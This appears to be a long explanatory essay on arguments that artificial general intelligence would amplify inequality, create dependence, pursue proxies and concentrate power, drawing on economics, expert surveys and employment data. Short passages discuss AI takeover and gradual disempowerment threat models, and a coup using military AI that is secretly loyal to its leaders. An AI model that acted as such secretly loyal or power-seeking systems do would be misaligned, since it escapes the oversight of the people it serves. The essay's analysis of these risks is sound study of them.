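# Arguments that artificial general intelligence would deepen social division, dependence and the concentration of power worldwide

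## The argument, its four claims and its sources

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as a skilled person across nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of the writing about its dangers concerns machines that escape human control, or criminals and terrorists who obtain powerful tools. Other writers focus on the damage AGI could do while working properly and serving paying customers within the law. They think a country could keep all its AGI systems under control and still become more unequal, reliant on systems nobody in it understands, and subject to a few people whom nobody can remove.

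The argument breaks down into four claims:

1. AGI would amplify social harms that already exist. Inequality, political division and disinformation are older than AI, and the claim is that AGI would make them larger than they would otherwise have been.
2. AGI would create dependence. People and institutions would come to rely on systems that they can neither understand nor control, and would lose the skills and alternatives they would need in order to stop.
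3. AGI would pursue proxies at the expense of wellbeing. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, as gross domestic product (GDP) often stands in for how well people live. A system that is very good at raising the number may do little for the goal, or harm it.
4. AGI would concentrate power in whoever controls it, so that others could neither check that power nor reverse it.

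Each claim can be true or false independently of the others. A government might tax AI profits heavily enough to keep incomes fairly equal while its leaders gained powers that voters could not control. The fourth claim would then be true and much of the first false. Or cheap AGI might spread to everyone, which would count against the fourth claim, but people might still be unable to check the machines' work.

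A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and compute is the computing power needed to train and run such models. Alignment usually means the match between what an AI system pursues and what a specified person or group wants it to pursue. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also apply the word to economies and states, and call these aligned to the degree that they satisfy what people want. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen, and it need not show that the harm will happen. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares this with NASA's practice of studying how a space mission might fail without first proving that it will.

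Writers define AGI differently. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, uses the term for models that perform as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The campaigner Aguirre, in Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, uses it for something that exceeds human capability. Kulveit and colleagues do not need a threshold, because their argument is based on small improvements that add up. For the four claims, the exact definition probably matters less than how much human work and judgement the systems can replace.

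### Machines that do as their owners ask

The best-known catastrophic threat model is AI takeover, which Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, describes as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humanity. The traditional case for it, as Bales notes in the polycrisis paper, depends on AI systems being both extremely eager for power and extremely good at getting it, and one can doubt either condition.

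The four claims do not depend on an AI that wants power. An AGI that did exactly what its owners asked could still put most of their employees out of work, because the owners might ask it to replace them. Carvalho describes the pressing problem as "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI", and thinks rule by an oligarchy that owns the AI might not be much better than defeat by the machines.

If this is right, some familiar safeguards do not address the problem. Developers train commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a bomb. Aguirre objects that these refusals do nothing about job losses or concentrated power, because those result from uses that the developer permits and profits from. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that alignment research aimed at making each system follow its designers' intentions is not enough to stop people from losing influence.

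The contrast with takeover becomes less clear in extreme cases. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could gain a great deal of power without seizing it, as firms and governments hand over one decision after another to keep up with their rivals. Bales adds that this would make a society much easier for AI systems to take over.

The argument also contains a tension. Carvalho fears that an elite will control the machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that humans will gradually lose control. Both could happen at different times or in different parts of society, but not over the same decisions at the same time. Evidence that owners keep firm control of their systems would therefore strengthen the fourth claim and weaken part of the second.

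### Misuse, accidents and structural change

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that sorting AI harms into misuse and accidents, as analysts used to do, leaves out a great deal. Misuse means using AI unethically, for instance to fake a video for political ends or to steer a bomb-carrying drone. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings.

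Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and all at once, which helped to cause and widen a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. They call a risk structural when a technology changes incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make damaging choices. In such cases, a change in one person's behaviour would barely affect the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where they suggest it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

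What looks like a simple accident can also have structural causes. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. The new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit at the time.

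Most of the harm in the four claims is structural. An employer who replaces staff with AI because rivals have done so does not mean to lower wages in general, and the software may work perfectly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, treats it as a defining property of systemic risks that they can arise even when AI systems are perfectly aligned and operate as designed.

The fit is incomplete, though. Some cases of power concentration are plainly misuse. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar considers leaders who stage a coup with military AI that is secretly loyal to them. Bales counts it as an accident when a system competently pursues an undesirable goal and no human intended the harm, which would cover some cases of the third claim.

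### Who makes the argument

Writers from several fields have made the argument. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, draws on political economy to explore three mechanisms by which AGI could concentrate the world economy, break democratic institutions and cause human productivity to collapse. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, asks how several harms could interact and together amount to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which arrive in one overwhelming event, from accumulative ones, in which smaller social harms build up past a critical threshold. In AI safety research, Kulveit and colleagues give an account of gradual disempowerment, and Hadshar focuses on small groups that could gain control of very large AI workforces. Aguirre campaigns against building AGI on the present course. The systems thinker Schmachtenberger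 argued in a podcast interview, The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and The Superorganism* (2023), that AI accelerates already dangerous global dynamics.

These writers differ in how much they assert. Carvalho explores what he calls a tail risk and accepts that AI may be much like earlier automation. Bales aims only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately leaves aside most of the ways AI could help. Hadshar's profile ranks power concentration among the most pressing problems in the world but lists reasons why power might stay dispersed, including strong commercial competition that gives consumers ever better models. Aguirre makes the stronger claim that powerful AI will dramatically undermine society if developers stay on their present course, so an objection that defeats Aguirre's version may not defeat Bales's.

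Several versions of the argument share a premise that is open to question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that such accounts assume technical progress will continue uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence.

### What a panel of experts estimated

The most systematic attempt to quantify these worries is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks in which they claimed expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible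 to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be by 2030. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual and once assuming governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts in the study gave "power centralization", which includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, an average 18.0% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 24.8. With pragmatic mitigations, their estimate fell to 11%. For competitive races between developers, they estimated 16.6% under business as usual and 7% with mitigations. They seem to consider concentrated power harder to mitigate. One expert attributed this to AI developers often being the people best placed to capture the benefits.

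The 18% is easy to misread because the definition of catastrophic is broad. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become very hard to reverse. A loss of $100 billion is about a tenth of the combined wealth that 80,000 Hours attributes to the world's three richest men. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when they found that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They concede that the examples within one level may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. The 18% therefore combines large financial losses with global democratic collapse, and doesn't show how much of the probability belongs to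 each.

The study has other limits as evidence of real frequencies. Only 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. The interval reflects uncertainty in the panel's average, not in the true risk. The estimates may also be too low, since slow social change is harder to picture on such a scale than sudden disasters. The experts were not asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2030. The numbers are better evidence of how the experts rank the risks. They place concentrated power in the same group as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and well above most of the other risks on the list.

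By contrast, dependence (listed as "overreliance and unsafe use") came 8th of the 24 risks when the researchers asked the whole panel to name their three greatest concerns, but 20th by severity. The two questions went to different groups, because only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may also have weighed things that the severity scale does not fully capture. This is quite likely, because the scale covers ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, but not the loss of skill or understanding. The low severity rank is therefore weak evidence that dependence would do little damage.

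### Where the disagreement lies

The panel disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes, especially for risks with no historical track record, such as power centralisation. A separate study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), helps to show what such disagreements consist of. The researchers used several language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They sorted the premises behind each opinion into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists to find the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved.

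In the debate about jobs, 47.8% of root disagreements were over forecasts, 37.8% over causes, 7.5% over current facts and 6.7% over values. The debate about human extinction and similar catastrophes was also mostly about causes (40.1%) and forecasts (25.7%). In the debate about AI and human relationships, causes were the largest category, at 42.3%, but disagreements over values and definitions were more common than in the other two debates. That sample was small, however, and values and definitions did not exceed the level expected from the speakers' premises by a statistically significant amount. The speakers were also guests of one technology podcast, and may share more values than the public does.

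Two of the pairings bear directly on the four claims. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help, which are questions that evidence can eventually answer. They also disagree about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent policy when some people lose by it. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, reports reductions in loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute them, but he doubts that relief from an artificial partner is the good that the measurements were meant to track, and more data on loneliness would not settle that.

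## What it means for a technology to amplify social harm

A technology amplifies a social harm when the harm already exists and the technology makes it larger than it would otherwise have been. If incomes in a country were becoming less equal before AI arrived, and would have continued to do so at the same rate without it, AI has not amplified the inequality. AI could amplify a harm even while that harm is shrinking, by slowing its decline.

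Researchers cannot observe what the world would be like without a technology, so they usually estimate this from places or groups that adopted it late or not at all. This is difficult with AI because it has spread so quickly. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that generative AI reached hundreds of millions of users within one to two years of release, which leaves few unaffected groups for comparison.

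A technology amplifies a social harm when it increases a harm that already exists. This differs from causing a new harm, as nuclear weapons did by producing radioactive fallout, which did not exist before them. It also differs from revealing a harm. If a bank's auditors use AI to search old loan files and find more cases of discrimination, the recorded number rises, but nobody has suffered more discrimination.

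A technology may also change a society so much that comparing the society with and without it stops making sense. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* describes how the car determined the layout of cities, and with it people's access to food, work and one another. It is hard to say how lonely a modern suburb would be without cars, because the suburb would not exist. AGI might similarly undermine some familiar measures, such as the unemployment rate, which would mean little if most people no longer expected to work for a living. The more AGI would transform society, the less anyone can infer about its effects from the history of earlier technologies.

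### Technology as a multiplier

The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama developed a general theory of amplification after helping start a Microsoft research laboratory in India. He oversaw or joined more than 50 projects there that used digital technology to help poor communities. He told Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no real-world impact. People lacked education or training, organisations were dysfunctional or corrupt, and some leaders did not care about the people they served.

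Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, argues that technology multiplies what people already intend and are able to do, rather than adding a fixed amount of good wherever it goes. It cannot supply intent or capacity, so it achieves very little where either is missing. He concludes that giving everyone the same technology will widen the gaps between people, because those who are richer and better educated start with more capacity.

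Suppose one person can do 10 units of useful work and another can do 2, and a computer triples the output of both. They now produce 30 and 6 units, so the gap has grown from 8 to 24, but the first person still produces five times as much as the second. Toyama makes the stronger claim that the rich become *proportionately* richer, which is true only if the technology multiplies their output by a larger factor than poor people's.

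Toyama gives three reasons why it would. Richer people have better access, because they can pay for equipment and its upkeep and because companies design products for customers with money. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, for example, but almost all the software in use there was in European ones. Richer people also have more capacity to use what they get. Toyama imagines an academic and a poor farmer who each have 24 hours and an internet-connected computer to raise money for charity, and he expects the academic to raise far more because of better education and contacts. Finally, people differ in motivation, and someone whose efforts have rarely brought results may reasonably prefer watching films to taking an accounting course.

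Much of Toyama's evidence comes from telecentres, internet cafés that governments, charities and companies set up in poor villages to promote development. At one in south India, a farmer saved his okra crop by consulting an expert over video. But a typical rural centre cost over $100 a month to run, most could not earn that much, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them. Computers in American public libraries, by contrast, seem to have benefited poorer users, which Toyama attributes to better basic education and stronger institutions. He also cites Mark Warschauer's research, which found that computers could improve teaching in well-run schools but made no difference or made it worse in struggling ones.

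The research on schools is better evidence for amplification than the research on telecentres, because the gap between good and bad schools grew. A telecentre that closes has done little for anyone, but it hasn't necessarily made inequality worse. Toyama also accepts that the telecentre research had limited rigour. He mentions that cable television appears to have empowered rural women in India, which fits his theory poorly. Television may have changed what those women wanted and thought possible, as well as amplifying what they already intended.

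One reply to Toyama in Boston Review objected that technological progress in developing countries had helped cut absolute poverty from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. This is a good answer to the claim that technology never helps the poor, but a weaker one to the amplification theory, because poverty can fall while the gap between rich and poor grows. The figures also do not separate the effect of technology from other causes.

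AGI puts more pressure on the first premise. A machine that performs about as well as a skilled person *is* capacity, and anyone with access to it might need much less of their own. If the farmer's computer could plan a campaign and write to donors as well as the academic can, the contest might be quite close. Experiments have already found that generative AI narrows the gap between novices and experts on some routine tasks. For AGI, I'd expect—

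if his point about access still holds—the size of the gap to depend less on users' skill and more on who can afford the best systems and whose purposes the developers build them for.

### Narrow goals and competition

Schmachtenberger reaches a gloomier conclusion by a different route. He is the best-known proponent of the theory of "metacrisis", which *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* summarises as the idea that the main global risks, such as environmental damage and war between great powers, have common structural and cultural roots. In his 2023 interview on The Great Simplification, he argued that AI would strengthen those roots. The argument has five steps:

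1. Organisations build AI to serve their own goals, such as profit for a company or national security for an army.
2. These goals are narrow, in that they leave out many of the costs to other people and to nature.
3. A better means of reaching a narrow goal produces more of the costs that the goal leaves out.
4. Competition punishes anyone who holds back, so even reluctant organisations have to adopt the technology.
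5. AI can improve almost every other technology, so all this happens across the whole economy at once.

His example is mining. If AI makes extraction cheaper, companies will open mines that were not worth opening before, which will increase both economic growth and environmental damage. This is a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total.

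The first step is hard to dispute. The second is true of many organisations, but governments can make them pay for the costs they ignore, or forbid the activity. Schmachtenberger accepts that a state can stop loggers from clearing its national forests. The third step depends on how much production grows. If AI halves the energy needed to make a tonne of steel, total energy use rises only if steel production more than doubles, which will happen only in some markets.

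Schmachtenberger illustrates the fourth step with the plough. Some cultures did not want to castrate and whip animals to pull one, but they produced less food than their neighbours and lost out to them. The step is most convincing between countries, where nobody can enforce an agreement to hold back. But he points out that even nuclear powers have refrained from striking first, because victory would have been as bad as defeat. On the fifth step, the generality of AI also helps people who are trying to do good, and he expects it to speed up work on cancer and clean energy. He offers no measurements of how the benefits and harms would balance out.

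Schmachtenberger and Toyama disagree about what tools do to people. Toyama argues that technology multiplies people's intentions, so the first task is to improve education and institutions. Schmachtenberger, relying on The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022), argues that tools also change how people think and behave, and then become impossible to do without. Toyama's own example of cable television gives this some support. If Schmachtenberger is right, good intentions at the start may not be enough.

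### Whether remedies would keep pace

A technology can amplify efforts to correct a harm as well as the harm itself. If AGI triples what a polluter can produce and also triples a regulator's ability to catch it, the harm may not grow. The argument therefore needs some reason to think that AGI would amplify harms more than the efforts to correct them.

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) describes the main risk of AGI as the amplification of human power and contradiction by removing old cognitive and institutional frictions. A company that wanted to fight every customer complaint, for instance, used to need many lawyers. With AGI, it could do so for almost nothing. Its customers could use AGI to write better complaints, but changing the law would still require a majority in a legislature. One organisation can often do harm alone, but repairing it may require many people to agree,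 and AI probably speeds up writing and analysis more than it speeds up agreement.

Financial incentives may also favor the developers who worry least about risk. Schmachtenberger argues that they reach the market first and can then spend their revenue on lobbying, while those who conclude that there is no safe way to proceed earn nothing from that conclusion. In a later interview, The Great Simplification (2024), he added that markets reward people for making new things, even when the best solution would be to remove the cause of a problem.

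The imbalance may not hold in every case. A bank whose customers lose money to AI-assisted fraud has the means and the motive to buy better defences. AI might also make agreement easier. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* points to Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy, but gives no estimate of how much such tools help. The imbalance seems most likely where one company or state can profit alone but many others must cooperate to repair the damage, as with arms races or pollution that crosses borders.

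### The direction of a technology as a choice

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give more weight to what happens before amplification, when people choose a technology's direction by deciding what to build and how to use it. The same scientific advance may lead to machines that replace workers or give them new things to do. They argue that those with the most power usually make the choice and persuade everyone else that it is simply progress. In their view, ordinary people benefit only when the technology makes their work more valuable and they have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

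Britain's steam-powered textile mills are one of the best historical cases. In the early decades of the factory system, Parliament banned trade unions, very few workers could vote, and courts could jail workers who broke their contracts. Young children worked long days in the mills. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

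The institutions then changed. An act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers there to ten hours a day. Many working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867, and unions gained firm legal standing in 1871. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 90% between 1840 and 1900, and real wages by 123%. The mills still used steam-driven spinning machines and looms, but their workers had shorter days and much better pay.

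The wage figures do not isolate the effect of institutions, because over the same century the machines improved, railways created new kinds of skilled work, and food became cheaper. Acemoglu and Johnson regard new kinds of work as part of the explanation. The evidence on child labour and working hours is more direct, since the law changed how owners could use machinery they already had.

Toyama could accept most of this, because institutions are among the things he thinks technology amplifies. But the case counts against any claim that AGI *must* make social harms worse. It is less reassuring about timing, because the mills had been running for about half a century before Parliament passed effective limits. British workers also had some leverage because owners needed their labour, and AGI might remove that leverage.

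### Whether slow adoption leaves time to adapt

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think there will be time to adapt. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will affect society as other powerful general-purpose technologies have, through a long process in which people and institutions have many chances to intervene.

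They divide that process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Each stage can only move so fast, and better models do little to speed up the last two. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their reply to critics later in 2025, cites air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Narayanan was still defending the view in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

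Others think that AI is spreading unusually fast. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, whereas electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is not the same as using it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

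The figures for 2026 mostly fit their description. A quarter of US businesses use AI, though the share exceeds 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau data cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

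Capability has grown much faster. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempts of 24 human experts at choosing AI research experiments. The model made 2.3 times as much progress with the same computing power, and this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If capability alone determined how fast businesses changed, the profit figures should have changed too.

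These figures are not enough to predict what happens next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that weak economic effects are consistent with slow adoption, but also with the early part of a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganising before a new technology raises productivity. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains. The review also describes the opposing argument that AGI could overcome the usual obstacles to adoption by learning on the job and adapting to each organisation. Today's adoption figures come from systems that mostly cannot do this. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

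Slow adoption would limit some harms much more than others. Job losses across an economy depend on how many employers adopt AI, so the Census figure is relevant to them. But a government that wants to watch its critics, or a firm that wants to dominate a market, needs only its own systems to work. Flat profits are also weak evidence that harm is flat. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that in fields such as legal services, gains from AI can feed an arms race between competitors that does little for society. Both sides in a lawsuit might spend more without earning more, while the courts become more crowded.

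*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that gradual effects would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, because slow change can also be radical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction, describing a group of experts who expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the existing economic and political order, but who still fear extreme concentration of power.

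Narayanan and Kapoor list inequality, concentrated power, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust among the large-scale risks of AI. They say these matter more if AI is a normal technology, because they come from people using it to advance their own interests. They dispute predictions of sudden and unstoppable change, not the claim about amplification. The adoption figures are fairly strong evidence against those predictions, but slow adoption only delays the effects of gradual amplification unless people use the delay to change the institutions that direct the technology. People may well do so, though British mill workers had to wait about fifty years for such change. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out this kind of resistance.

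## Inequality of income and wealth within and between countries

People get income either from working or from owning capital, such as shares, land and machinery. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. In most countries a small minority owns most of the capital, while the great majority of households live mainly on pay.

Bales describes several ways AI could widen income gaps. It could take over tasks that low-paid workers do, which would push their wages down further. It could make people who already earn a lot even more valuable to their employers. It could also shift income from workers to owners, which would affect lawyers and programmers as well as people in routine jobs.

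The expert panel of Saeri and colleagues gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with pragmatic mitigations. They rated only five of the 24 risks that high. But the study's definition of catastrophe was broad enough to include an ordinary recession in one large country, if AI caused it.

### How automation changes what workers earn

The standard account comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a set of tasks. To make a shirt, for example, somebody or something has to design it, spin the yarn, weave and dye the cloth, keep the accounts and sell the result. Either people or capital (which includes software) can do each task, and new technology changes who does what:

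1. A machine takes over a task that people used to do. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect, and it always lowers the labour share in the industry.
2. The machine does the task more cheaply, so the economy produces more, and demand rises for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect.
3. Technology also creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. This is the reinstatement effect, and it raises the labour share.

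Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by the labour share. In the simplest version of the model, the labour share is the fraction of tasks that people do. Suppose people do 60% of the tasks in an economy that produces 100 units, so workers receive 60. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks, the labour share falls to 50%, and workers as a group earn less unless output rises to at least 120. If new tasks for people later replace machine tasks that make up a tenth of the total, the labour share returns to 60%.

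A mediocre technology can be worse for workers than a brilliant one, because it can displace many of them while raising productivity only slightly. An automated phone menu, for example, may replace many receptionists but save the company very little, because receptionists' wages were already low.

New tasks have created many jobs in the past. When farm machinery displaced American agricultural workers, factories and offices hired many people for work that had barely existed before. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. They also estimate that over the last 30 years displacement has been stronger than in the decades before, and the creation of new tasks considerably weaker. These estimates are indirect, because they attribute to changing tasks any movement in an industry's labour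 share that the rest of their model does not explain. Weaker trade unions could produce some of the same movement. But the estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation and new tasks across industries.

### When machines can do nearly every task

New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens as this stops being true. They break jobs into very small operations, such as recalling a theory or recognising the expression on a student's face, and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. On this view, new occupations only combine old operations in new ways. Writing prompts for chatbots was a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, reading the output and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could do all three could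 do the new job from the day it appeared.

Wages in their model depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes workers into the tasks that are left, where they compete with one another and bid down pay. Investment adds machines, which makes people more valuable in the tasks that machines cannot do. If there is always a long tail of harder tasks, Korinek and Suh's parameter values imply three possible long-run outcomes:

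- When machines take over less than about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18%, wages fall until a person earns no more than the machine that could do the same work, and they stay there.

Korinek and Suh then simulate four futures. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep up. In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first but collapse before automation is complete. In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. In the last simulation, AI automates a large share of work in one burst but leaves some tasks that are hard to automate. Wages collapse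 too, but start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

With the values that Korinek and Suh use, the wage falls from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a loss of nearly two-thirds, in an economy that goes on to grow by 18% a year. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios, emphasises that wages may fall even if full automation never happens, as long as automation is fast enough.

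These results depend on several assumptions. The basic model leaves out AI's effect on invention, and when Korinek and Suh add it, wages can rise along with the rest of the economy. They also consider people who insist on human priests and judges. Enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do all the work. Scarce natural resources have the opposite effect. If production needs a mineral in fixed supply, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years human work has lost its scarcity value. The model also takes the pace of automation as given, and businesses' slow adoption of AI so far is a reason to doubt the five-year scenario.

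None of these simulations models inequality directly. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the capital. When its wages collapse, it still receives all the income from the machines, so it becomes much richer. A collapse in wages makes people poor only if they own little of the capital.

### Relative and absolute loss

A group suffers a relative loss when its share of total income falls, and an absolute loss when it can buy less than before. An example with made-up but plausible numbers shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives 25% of all income from work and 2% of all income from capital, and the share of total income that comes from work falls from 60% to 30%.

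| | Before | Labour share halves | Labour share halves and output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Poorer half: income from work | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Poorer half: income from capital | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Poorer half: total income | 15.8 | 8.9 | 17.8 |
| Poorer half: share of all income | 15.8% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Richer half: total income | 84.2 | 91.1 | 182.2 |

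If output stays the same, the poorer half lose income, both in absolute terms and relative to the richer half. If output doubles, their income rises from 15.8 to 17.8 units, but the richer half now receive about ten times as much as they do, up from about five. Their pay does not rise, and the whole gain comes from the little capital they own. Output has to grow by about 78% for their income to return to 15.8 units.

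To prevent the relative loss in this example with a labour share of 30%, the poorer half would need either 48% of all income from work, which would mean almost equal pay across the country, or about 12% of all income from capital. AI tools that make pay more equal would therefore have to make it very equal to offset a large fall in the labour share. Taxes and income schemes could also prevent the loss, and a later section discusses them.

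Even if the labour share fell to zero, growth might eventually restore the poorer half's old standard of living. They would have only their 2% of capital income, so output would have to rise almost eightfold, which would take between 12 and 13 years at Korinek and Suh's 18% a year. But the poorer half would probably not keep their 2%. Without wages, they would have to spend their dividends or sell their shares to live, while richer people could reinvest. Korinek and Suh also expect that compute may earn very high returns until investors have built enough of it, which would favour whoever owned it early.

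An absolute gain in income may also be worth less than it looks. AI could make legal advice and entertainment very cheap, but it cannot add land in the middle of a city. If the incomes of the poorer half rise by an eighth while those of the richer half double, the richer half may outbid them for housing.

### Novices and new recruits

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI at work, suggests that AI can reduce inequality, at least among people who do the same job. The study followed 5,172 customer-support agents while a company gave some of them an AI assistant before others. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents decided whether to use them. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, and less experienced workers gained the most, as The Straits Times reports in *AI was supposed to kill this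 industry* (2026). The most skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on past chats, so its suggestions could give newcomers some of what the best agents knew.

The staggered introduction makes this fairly strong evidence about productivity, but it is much weaker evidence about income, because a novice who resolves more complaints does not necessarily get a raise. It also cannot show whether employers will hire as many novices once each can do more.

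Hiring looks worse in payroll data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyse monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, then compare workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

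Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. The first group is therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the second. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The difference comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than firing them, and base pay has hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do the task themselves.

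The gap has widened since the first version of the study, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% now, on the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have come to prefer. This increase is smaller than the headlines suggest because the original figure of 13% came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

They stress that they have not shown that AI is the cause. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, around the time of the pandemic, and the gap shrinks when they account for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Higher interest rates, which made technology companies hire less, are an alternative explanation, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. AI seems likely to explain part of the gap, though nobody knows how much.

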